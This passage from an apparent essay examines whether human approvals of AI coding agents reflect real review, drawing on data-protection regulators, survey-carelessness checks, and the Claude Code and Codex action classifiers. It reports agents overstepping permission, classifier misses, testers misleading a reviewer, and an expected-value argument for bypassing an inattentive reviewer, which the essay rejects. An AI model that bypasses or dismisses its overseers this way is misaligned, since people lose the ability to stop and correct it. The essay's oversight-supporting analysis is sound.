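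Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July statement, Cigna (2023) described the process as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller statement, it put the number at about 50 and said it pays 94% of the claims automatically, while medical directors review those whose codes don't match. Patients later sued, and a judge sided partly with the company, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

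The 94% figure measures how many claims avoided refusal, not how long doctors spent on the rest. Cigna's list may well have been right about most of the refused claims. But if the list alone determined a refusal, the doctor's signature added no evidence about that claim. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the refusal of a $350 vitamin D test, and an outside doctor who read his medical record found the test justified. A single appeal can't establish an error rate, but this one depended on facts that nobody could have taken from the file in 1.2 seconds.

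### Inspection

An agent that has edited 14 files may ask for approval with a one-line summary and a link to the diff, a line-by-line display of what the edits add and remove. If the edits appear only in the diff, someone who approves without opening it has not seen them. Opening the diff is much weaker evidence that someone reviewed the edits, because it takes only one click.

Scrolling to the end is weak evidence that the reviewer read the text, and only if the pace is plausible. Someone who passes 400 lines in three seconds is probably looking for the approve button rather than reading. Running a test takes more effort and can produce a fact that the agent did not supply, but only about what the test covers. For example, a test of the login page does not show which database tables are safe to drop.

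The harness records only what happens inside it. A programmer may check the tables in a separate database program, or may have built them and already know the answer. The lack of any recorded inspection is therefore strong evidence of carelessness only when the person had no other way to know the facts.

An inspection is most useful when it goes beyond the agent's own account. The Dutch authority asks organisations whether their reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day, which the algorithm's output did not show.

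The harness also has to link each inspection to a particular case. *Meaningful human involvement* reports what the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, found when it examined employers' use of automated recruitment tools. Most employers regarded the tools as decision support, because hiring managers looked at the candidates' scores and chose whom to advance. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

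In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections rubber-stamped, and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An average such as "the manager opened 60% of applications" would hide the problem, because the unopened applications belong almost entirely to rejected candidates.

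### Variation

Someone who reads each request should take longer over a hard case than an easy one. If a programmer typically takes two seconds to approve a command that lists files and 40 seconds to approve one that drops tables, those times are consistent with reading. Two seconds for both suggests habitual approval. Fifteen seconds for both is harder to interpret, but it could come from someone who checks the prompt at intervals while doing something else.

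These comparisons work best within one person's replies, because people read at different speeds. They could also help check self-reports. For example, most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they look harder at risky requests.

The ICO's hiring manager spent time on green candidates and almost none on red ones, so the review time varied with the tool's label, not with the difficulty of the case. The same could happen if an agent marks its requests "low risk" or "high risk" and the programmer reads only the high-risk ones. Testing for independent judgement therefore requires the harness to rate each request itself, based on features such as whether the command deletes anything or how many files it affects.

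A person's answers should vary with the case too, although a good agent may give them few reasons to say no. The Dutch authority suggests having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm, and mixing randomly chosen cases with those the algorithm selected. It also suggests varying how results appear, but warns that a different presentation may change the decision.

Variation is a pattern across many replies, so it cannot show that a person examined a particular proposal. It is better for setting a starting estimate for that person, and the time and inspection behind a single reply can then raise or lower that estimate.

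### Lessons from careless survey answers

Survey researchers have long had to find people who click through a questionnaire without reading it, and one of their checks is response time. Huang and colleagues (2012) made an educated guess that a person needs at least two seconds per question.

A second check looks for long runs of identical answers. Many questionnaires include questions that reverse the meaning of others, so an honest person has to vary their answers. Someone who agrees both that they are usually calm and that they are usually anxious has probably not read both statements. Permission prompts contain no such reversals, so even the earlier reviewer with the 90% catch rate would approve 50 in a row about 14% of the time.

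Trap items, a third check, are questions with only one acceptable answer, such as one that tells the reader to choose "disagree". Seeded tests apply the same idea to permission prompts. Someone who picks at random among five options has a one in five chance of passing one trap, but less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row.

*Identifying Careless Responses in Survey Data* (Meade and Craig, 2012) compared several such checks and identified about 10% to 12% of students as careless in a long survey taken for course credit. Some careless students answered at random and others in a regular pattern, and no single type of check found both. Meade and Craig also simulated random answers, so that they knew which ones were careless, and found that how well each check worked depended heavily on the data.

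Even a check with known error rates can mean different things in different groups. Suppose one flags 80% of careless people and wrongly flags 5% of careful ones:

| | Survey: 11% careless | Permission prompts: 85% careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people among those flagged | 34% | 1% |
| Careless people among those who pass | 3% | 54% |

In the survey, a third of the people flagged would not be careless. For the prompts, almost everyone flagged would be careless, but so would more than half of those who passed. When a harness adopts a survey check, a failed check is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than a passed check is of care.

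### How regulators decide whether a review is real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The restriction doesn't apply if an organisation can show that a human really reviewed the decision, so regulators have had to decide what separates a real review from an empty one. Their criteria are also useful for judging approvals of actions that aren't decisions about people, such as deleting old branches.

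EU guidelines, which the Dutch authority quotes, require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and do not let an organisation avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A person may make the final choice but rely on the score so heavily that it effectively determines the outcome.

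The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards. Whether a decision counts as automated still depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, sets out five criteria. The person should:

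- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO expects the person to meet these criteria for every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because nobody reviews the decisions between them. Organisations should also record how the person was involved. The guidance is still unfinished. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

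The Dutch draft focuses more on what happens in practice. Its questions cover how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they handle a day, how often they overrule the algorithm and what happens to them when they do. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject results and occasionally inserting misleading ones. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

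In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions*, from the French regulator CNIL, cites a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the company told Reuters its policies include human reviews. The dispute illustrates why a written policy is weaker evidence than a record of what somebody did in each case.

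Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For certain uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

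Most of these criteria concern whether a person could have done a real review. Authority, training and access to the facts are necessary, but someone can have all three and still press Enter without reading. Logs of time, inspection and variation help show whether a review took place.

### An evidence list from finance

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard way for banks to document what an agent may do and who supervises it. It divides agents into five tiers of autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action and sees which specific resource it affects. In T3, the agent handles a whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

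An agent belongs in T2 only if the approval log shows that the approvals have substance. If people consistently approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings require. To support a T2 claim, they list six kinds of evidence, each of which has a weakness:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | Replies too fast for reading | A slow reply may come from a distracted person |
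| Edit rate | How often people change a proposal | Falls when the agent improves |
| Rejection rate | How often people refuse | Depends on how many proposals are bad |
| Resource display | Whether the prompt names what the action affects | Describes the prompt, not the person |
| Consequence display | Whether the prompt shows what will follow | Describes the prompt, not the person |
| Sampled review quality | How well people judged a sample of cases | Takes expert time and covers few cases |

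They add seeded tests, which they call habituation testing. Their list has no cut-offs, so two banks could disagree about whether the same log shows that approval had become a reflex. But reclassifying the agent has a practical advantage over urging people to be more careful, because the bank then has to justify the agent's real level of independence, perhaps with tighter limits on what it can do.

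Hsu and colleagues also argue that no outside benchmark can replace a bank's own approval logs for measuring whether its staff read what they approve, though one might measure how an agent behaves.

### Combining the signals into one probability

The harness can use each signal to update the probability that the person examined the proposal. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the programmer examines 15% of proposals, close to the 17% in one version of the two-state model, and replies to this one, "Yes, but not the staging table." People name a relevant detail like this 40% of the time when they have examined the proposal and 2% of the time when they haven't, perhaps because they always worry about that table.

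Of 1,000 replies, 150 come from people who examined the proposal, and 60 of those name a detail. The other 850 come from people who did not examine it, and 17 of those name a detail. So 60 of the 77 replies that name a detail (78%) come from people who examined the proposal.

A reply without a detail changes the estimate much less, because most people who look also have nothing to add. It lowers the probability from 15% to about 10%.

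Suppose the harness also recorded that the programmer opened a list of recent queries for each table. 70% of people who examine a proposal open the list, compared with 10% of those who don't. If the two signals were independent, the probability that the programmer examined the proposal would rise from 78% to 96%.

But these signals probably aren't independent. Someone may open the list, notice the word "staging" near the top, and mention it without considering the other tables. Suppose that, among people who named a detail, 90% of those who examined the proposal and 80% of those who didn't had opened the list. Opening the list then raises the probability that someone examined the proposal only from 78% to 80%, because most of the apparent gain came from counting the same glance twice.

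Time overlaps with inspection in the same way. Opening a list and scrolling through it takes several seconds, so a harness that has already credited the inspection should give little extra credit for the delay.

With enough data, a harness could avoid the problem by counting how often each combination of signals occurs among people who examined a proposal and among those who did not. The data must cover rare combinations, and even three yes-or-no signals have eight combinations. A simpler rule is to group signals that tend to occur together and use only the strongest in each group. This discards some information, but it keeps the harness from counting one glance at the screen as three separate checks.

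### Checking the score

Nobody can directly observe whether a person examined a proposal, so a team needs an indirect way to test the score, such as seeded tests. The harness calculates a score for each planted prompt, groups the prompts by score, and compares the catch rates.

If people catch 80% of the planted faults they examine, a group with scores around 10% should catch about 8% of all its planted faults, and a group with scores around 78% should catch about 62%. If both groups catch about 14%, the score is measuring something other than examination, such as how slowly people type. With 100 tests in the low-scoring group, chance could move its catch rate by about five percentage points either way. The team should also set the signals' weights using one set of tests and check them on another, because a score usually fits the data used to build it better than it fits new data.

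A person who catches a planted fault will often name it in the reply, so a score that gives credit for naming details would predict success partly from the success itself. The team can avoid this by calculating the score for planted prompts from time and inspection alone. It can separately test whether people who name details on ordinary prompts catch more faults elsewhere in the same session.

### Gaming

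Once people know what goes into a score, they can produce the signals without checking the agent's work. A programmer or a script can wait ten seconds before pressing Enter, or open the diff and close it. If a harness disables the approve button for ten seconds, it also loses fast approvals as evidence that someone didn't read, because everyone then takes at least ten seconds.

Targets can push behaviour in either direction. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared cases. Rewarding slowness might produce long pauses instead of careful reading, and a target for rejections might lead people to refuse harmless commands.

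Organisations also have reasons to inflate the score. An employer that wants its hiring process to count as human has a reason to want logs showing managers opening files, just as the employers in the ICO's review had a reason to describe their tools as decision support. Someone with no stake in the result should therefore set the weights.

Signals that require knowledge of the particular case are harder to fake. A person can wait without reading, but can't reliably reject a planted command or name a job that still uses a table without knowing something about the case. Varying the planted faults also makes it harder to pass by memorising them. The other signals are safest as rough guides, tested regularly to detect changes in their meaning.

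### The privacy cost

A harness that times replies and logs scrolling monitors a person at work. Over several months, the records could show when the programmer takes breaks, slows down or has a bad week, none of which the agent needs to know.

Monitoring meant to encourage objections can also discourage them. The Dutch authority cites public employment offices in Poland, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded any change they made, such as a correction to a client's data. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes. An analyst who saw only the low rejection rate might have concluded that staff weren't reading the algorithm's output, when some may have seen errors and kept quiet.

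In response, the authority advises the organisation to let reviewers overrule the algorithm without punishing them for mistakes, and to consider how it carries out and explains the monitoring. The authority still expects the organisation to assess the quality of reviews, so the protection has limits.

A company that used the scores to manage its staff could create a new legal problem. One of the ICO's examples of a solely automated decision is an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay from predicted productivity. A system that cut programmers' pay for low examination scores, with no meaningful human involvement, would be much the same.

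The ICO's advice to keep a record of each person's involvement conflicts with the aim of collecting little data. A harness can reduce the conflict by processing the detailed data on the programmer's own machine and keeping only a short entry, such as "opened the list of queries, replied after more than ten seconds, excluded one table". It can delete the keystroke times and scroll positions once it has calculated the score. A team usually needs only group totals, without names, to check whether the score still works.

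## How an agent should discount an approval

If a person probably approved a proposal without examining it, their "yes" is weak evidence, and the agent should check more, do less or ask again. It should never treat a weak reply as a reason to act without permission or to override a "no".

The agent needs this limit because its risk estimate can favor acting despite a refusal. In the earlier calculation, a proposal that the better reviewer rejected was still more likely to be good than bad, so an agent that followed only its estimate might go ahead. But a refusal withholds permission even if it reveals little about the action.

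The harm from an error in the estimate also depends on what the agent does with a low rating. Underrating a careful reviewer wastes a few minutes if it leads to an extra check, but it could remove the only person able to stop a bad action if it lets the agent ignore that reviewer.

The limit also rules out repeating a question until the answer changes. If an agent may ask once more after a refusal, and a reviewer's two answers are independent, a bad action gets through unless the reviewer refuses twice. The weaker reviewer's catch rate then falls from 13.6% to 1.8%, and the stronger reviewer's falls from 90% to 81%. After a refusal, the agent should ask again only if it has found something the person didn't know.

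### From a reply to a decision

An agent can decide what to do in four steps. It works out what the person's words authorise, estimates the risk that the action is still bad after the reply, multiplies that risk by the loss a bad action would cause, and compares the result with the time and effort another check would take.

The "ok" given to the agent that offered to drop four database tables authorises it to drop those four tables, once. If the agent then notices a fifth unused table, it has to ask about that one separately. If dropping sessions_tmp fails because something else depends on it, the "ok" doesn't cover forcing the deletion and removing the dependent objects too. The agent should work out what the approval covers before doing any arithmetic, since an action isn't authorised just because its risk is tiny.

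Now suppose there is a 2% chance that one of the tables is still in use, and that losing it would mean 1,000 minutes of work. The weaker reviewer's approval, with a likelihood ratio of 0.89, lowers the risk to 1.8%, which leaves an expected loss of about 18 minutes. The better reviewer's approval lowers the risk to 0.2% and leaves about 2 minutes. Searching the company's code for the table names would delay the work by five minutes. If the search never misses a table that is in use, it is worth doing after the weaker approval but not after the better one.

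The size of the possible loss determines whether the quality of the approval matters:

| Loss if a table is in use | Expected loss after the weaker approval | Expected loss after the better approval | Is a five-minute check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 0.2 minutes | No |
| 1,000 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.1 minutes | Only after the weaker approval |
| 10,000 minutes | 179 minutes | 21 minutes | Yes |

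With these figures, a careful approval and a careless one lead to different decisions only when the loss is between about 280 and 2,380 minutes. The agent can accept either approval below that range and should check after either one above it, so it needs to assess the reviewer only for commands whose potential loss falls within the range.

If the loss would be 1,000 minutes, the agent could skip the search only if the reviewer caught at least 76% of bad proposals of this kind. Anthropic's paid testers caught far fewer, so an agent that knows nothing about its reviewer should probably search.

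The search would miss a program that assembles a table's name while running. After the weaker approval, the search is still worthwhile if it finds at least 28% of the tables in use. A check that often raised false alarms would have to find more, because each false alarm also takes time.

Sometimes the agent can reduce the loss from a mistake instead of its probability, which helps however careless the reviewer was. If it backs up the tables first, a mistake might take 20 minutes to repair instead of 1,000. The expected loss after the weaker approval is then under half a minute, so a two-minute backup is a better choice than the five-minute search.

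A safer version of an action can still need permission. The programmer may be deleting audit_2023 because the company must erase the personal data in it, and a backup would defeat the purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced edition of the company's rules for its models, gives an example. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them, then waits for an answer.

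If no practical check or safer version is available, the agent should compare the remaining expected loss with the action's benefit. Dropping four small tables might save ten minutes of maintenance, which doesn't justify an expected loss of 18. The agent should explain this and leave the decision to the programmer.

### How Claude Code and Codex read permission

According to Anthropic, the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job whose name matched best. The classifier would block that because the user never identified the job, and it could have belonged to someone else.

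The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents going too far, which shows that the rule is hard to apply. In some of the misses, the user had approved a similar action before, and the classifier treated that single approval as standing consent. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

More than half of those misses came from the classifier's second stage. The first stage is a quick filter that missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. It cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also let through enough overeager ones to raise the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

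The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest bad actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

This design makes a bare approval hard to interpret. If the agent asks about the four tables in ordinary prose, the classifier receives the "ok" but not the question. A reply that names the tables would still make sense on its own.

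OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. This reviewer considers what the user intended and how much harm the action could do, and it requires a clearer request from the user for a more dangerous action. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly requested them. According to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), the reviewer approves low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that have a "sufficient level of user authorization".

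In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, this reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic tested its classifier on cases from real sessions, so the results don't show which is better.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer sees the messages that the agent showed the user and the relevant tool results, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. The reviewer can therefore match an "ok" to the question the user was answering, but the agent's wording might also sway it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved.

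When the reviewer denies an action, Codex must find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and it may not pursue the same result through a workaround. The user can override the denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex ends its turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, and Claude Code hands control to a person after three in a row or 20 in a session.

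These systems assess which actions the user's words authorise and how dangerous the action is. Neither company mentions adjusting for how likely the user was to have read the request. A reflexive "yes" to a clearly described deletion authorises it, but should not lower the system's estimate of the danger.

A harness can enforce a permission requirement more reliably than instructions to the model can. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, tested agents on 50 airline customer-service tasks with rules requiring the customer's explicit confirmation before any change. Some of the simulated customers pressed the agent to skip that step. A standard agent made changes without the required "yes" in 13 of the 50 tasks with one model, and in 29 of 128 attempts with another. Sikaroudi's software offers the model only the tools the rules allow at that point. With it, the agent made no unconfirmed changes,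 and its success rate did not differ significantly. The benchmark's scoring missed most of the violations, so a team that looked only at completed tasks would probably not have noticed them.

Software of this kind can ensure that a "yes" comes before a change, but not that the person read what they were agreeing to, so the agent still has to estimate the remaining risk.

### What the model specifications ask for

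AI companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models to agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy", covering which goals to pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when to pause for approval. A model was not allowed to go outside that scope even when doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. If it passed work to other agents, they had to keep to the same scope and obey any later request to stop.

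The company replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which they could not do under the old edition. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may matter little in practice because users could already authorise many side effects. Under the new edition, models also must not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly.

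Under either edition, a vague "ok" should not waive the usual care over side effects. The programmer would have to say something like "drop them without a backup".

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be more cautious about instructions that unlock a behaviour than about ones that restrict it (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). When a user's message contains text that claims to come from the company running the service, Claude should be wary if the text grants new freedoms. It can simply follow a request to be more careful, since it would do that for the user anyway. Likewise, an agent should be cautious when it doubts a "yes", but it should not discount a "no" merely because the reply is doubtful.

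An agent should take particular care with approvals relayed by another agent. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information and not as instructions. If a copy reports that "the user approved dropping audit_2023", Claude has evidence that the user may have said so, but it should look for the user's own message, especially since the deletion is permanent.

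Authority can also appear to grow when a main agent delegates work to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions in place of the user's messages, so any task it is given looks fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while it is still possible to see whether the user or the main agent chose it.

Explicit permission isn't enough to justify the gravest actions. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, "even if asked to do so". They also consider needless questions during simple tasks a fault, so an agent can't satisfy them by asking about everything. They prefer that Claude raise concerns before it starts. An agent that doubts an approval to drop four database tables should check before dropping the first, since stopping after two could leave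 the database in a worse state than either finishing or never starting.

### How deference depends on the person

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues models when a machine should defer to a person. In it, a robot can do worse by waiting for an unreliable human than by acting alone, which is a less comfortable conclusion than these documents reach.

Suppose dropping the tables saves 200 minutes if they are unused and loses 1,000 if one is in use, with the same 2% risk. Acting at once saves 176 minutes on average (0.98 × 200 − 0.02 × 1,000). Waiting for the better reviewer saves about 188, because that person stops most of the bad deletions. Waiting for the weaker reviewer saves only about 173, because that person blocks 3% of the good deletions and stops too few bad ones to make up for it. An agent that only maximised the average time saved would ask the better reviewer and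 bypass the weaker one.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what the person wants can do better than one that follows every order literally. But the robot's performance suffers if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are. The paper suggests that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

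An agent's estimates of its reviewer are likely to be wrong in these ways. Even after twenty seeded tests, a wide range of catch rates remains plausible, and most agents will have no tests. The agent may also have misjudged the value of the deletion. In the example, bypassing the weaker reviewer gains about three minutes on average, but only if every figure is right.

Askell and colleagues add that a calculation about a single action leaves out people's need to be able to stop and correct the model. Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without anyone noticing. A model with bad values would presumably get its estimates wrong too, so those estimates can't justify removing the person who might catch the problem.

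The one-way limit keeps the useful part of the theory, which is that an agent should give an unreliable person's "yes" less weight as evidence and do more checking of its own. The agent gives up whatever it would have gained by bypassing that person.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies what happens when the machine knows something the person doesn't. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast way to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. To her, a safe retrieval is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, so the proposal looks worth 49 on average (0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840). She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 34%.

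Asking her carries a penalty of 100. Because the robot expects her to say yes, it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If she knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would take the question as a warning and stop the retrieval.

The operator in this example is careful and rational, but her "yes" would reflect only what she generally expects of the robot's proposals and would give the robot no information about the bracket. An agent in this position should not let an approval outweigh a specific danger that it has found and the person hasn't. Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask, but a real agent can simply withdraw the proposal and report the broken bracket.

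### People may decide without giving reasons

The programmer is entitled to want four tables deleted and doesn't have to explain why to the agent. An agent that demanded reasons for every short answer would be unpleasant to use and paternalistic, since it would replace the user's view of what is good for them with its own.

But the agent can discount an approval without questioning the programmer's choice. It is unsure about facts the programmer may have missed, and it can often check those without asking anyone. If it searches the code and finds nothing that still uses the tables, it drops them as instructed. If it finds that the refunds job still reads orders_old, it can report that in one sentence, so that if the programmer approves again, they do so knowing about the job.

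Anthropic and OpenAI both then leave the decision to the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life and work. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should then try to do it the user's way. Under OpenAI's new edition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a model may help a user reconsider before sending an angry email, but it must not treat its own prediction of what the user will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made".

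Under that principle, an agent can't skip the question because it is confident the programmer would say yes, or cancel an informed "yes" because it is confident the programmer will regret it.

The objection is strongest when the loss would affect only the person who decides. If the tables are part of a personal project and the programmer says "I haven't checked, just drop them", the programmer has accepted the risk, and the agent should normally go ahead. The objection is much weaker when other people would bear the loss, because the programmer can't accept it on their behalf. If the refunds job belongs to another team, the agent should count the loss in full and ask for approval from someone who can speak for that team.

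In cases between these, the agent may not know who would be harmed by the deletion. Many companies don't record who depends on a table, and an agent that assumed the worst would treat every routine deletion as a danger to other people. A quick search for other users of the table is a reasonable compromise, since it takes little of the programmer's time and doesn't question their authority.

### More questions can make answers worse

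If an agent responds to every weak approval with another question, the answers may become even weaker. OpenAI's 2025 edition also warned that repeated confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% later. For an action with a 2% risk of losing 1,000 minutes, an approval leaves an expected loss of about 17.2 minutes at the higher rate and 19.6 at the lower one. If extra questions caused a drop of that size, each later approval of this kind would leave about 2.4 more minutes of expected loss, or roughly 49 minutes over 20 approvals, on top of the time the person spent answering. The real effect of one more question is unknown.

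The agent should therefore ask again only after it has considered what it can check or make reversible by itself. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how many interruptions this can avoid. In a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would otherwise have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer approach for four of those and asked the user about the other three.

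These figures show that the agent interrupts people less often, but they don't show that it makes fewer mistakes, because the automated reviewer also misses some bad actions. Still, a person who receives three questions instead of 720 is more likely to read each one. The agent should save its questions for facts that only that person can supply, such as whether "old" meant a month or a year.

### Agents that grade their overseers

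An agent that estimates how careful its reviewers are might learn to dismiss them. It could start by noting that a programmer rarely reads commands and end by treating the programmer's objections as noise. This is plausible because, in the off-switch calculation, an agent that maximised expected value would already bypass the weaker reviewer.

Under the one-way limit, a low rating can only give the agent more checks to do, so an agent trained to finish tasks quickly gains no immediate benefit from underrating reviewers. It may benefit from overrating them, because a high rating lets it skip checks. It might therefore learn to treat every "ok" as a careful review, so a team should watch for overrating as well as underrating.

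The agent doing the work should not rate its reviewer's attention. Trębacz and colleagues note that the main Codex agent is trained to complete the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. They give the decision to a separate agent with a narrower job. A harness could also estimate a reviewer's attention separately. The working agent might then receive only an instruction such as "search for other uses of these tables first", and never see the reviewer's score.

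The harness should also enforce refusals in code that doesn't use the score. Then even an agent that has learned to dismiss its reviewer can't run a command the reviewer refused, at least through the tools the harness controls.

An organisation can still use low ratings as a reason to remove people from the process. Anthropic made a similar argument for auto mode, citing its testers' low catch rate. The argument may be right for many routine commands, where an automated reviewer catches more and doesn't tire. But the decision to replace a reviewer belongs to the people who are responsible for the system and can examine the evidence and reverse the change. An agent that finds its reviewer inattentive can report this to those people, but it still needs the reviewer's permission until they decide otherwise.

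## Asking questions whose answers carry information

Besides discounting a weak "yes", an agent can ask questions that are harder to answer without looking. The form of a question limits how much information any answer can carry. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, and only if both answers are equally likely. If people approve 97% of prompts, then however carefully they read, the limit falls to about 0.19 bits per reply.

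How much an agent can learn also depends on what it asks about. If it thinks "old branches" is equally likely to mean a month old or a year old, asking which can give it up to one bit. That is about twelve times the 0.081 bits it can gain by asking whether an action is bad when the chance is 1%. A menu of four equally likely answers raises the limit to two bits. The actual gain can be lower than these limits, since someone who clicks on the menu at random produces two bits of variation but gives the agent no information.

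### Asking less often

Each question uses some of the person's attention, so an agent should first decide which questions not to ask. Turan studied this choice in a simulation with 125 actions, 83 of which he labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to run at all. A language model scored each action for risk, and the harness asked a simulated reviewer about every action that scored above a threshold.

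The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, reaches a capacity, *C*. Each further review lowers the catch rate, *r*, by two percentage points until it reaches 20%:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is catching half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can get through because the model scored them too low to ask about, or because the tired reviewer approved them.

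| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan also did the calculation without fatigue, treating a missed action of the most dangerous kind as 50 times as bad as a needless question. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

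The advantage of asking less follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people. The percentages are a poor guide to real settings because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and the reviewer made no mistakes at first. Anthropic's paid testers provide some evidence that performance declines, but they started out performing much worse than Turan's reviewer.

Asking less often is safer only if the agent or harness can sort actions by risk reasonably well. A rough example uses the testers' catch rates, about 17% early in a session and 5% later, and a session of 100 actions, of which ten each have a 5% risk of being bad and the other 90 each have a 0.1% risk. Asking only about the ten riskier actions would catch about 85 bad actions per 1,000 sessions. Asking about all 100 would catch about 65, if the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% halfway through. Asking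 about ten chosen at random would catch only about ten.

An agent can also group its questions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. That works for edits the person can undo, but the agent needs to ask before deleting anything.

Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses developers' decisions and feedback to adjust when coding agents ask for input. A system like this would have to discount reflexive approvals, or a long run of them could teach it to stop asking.

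### Asking about consequences

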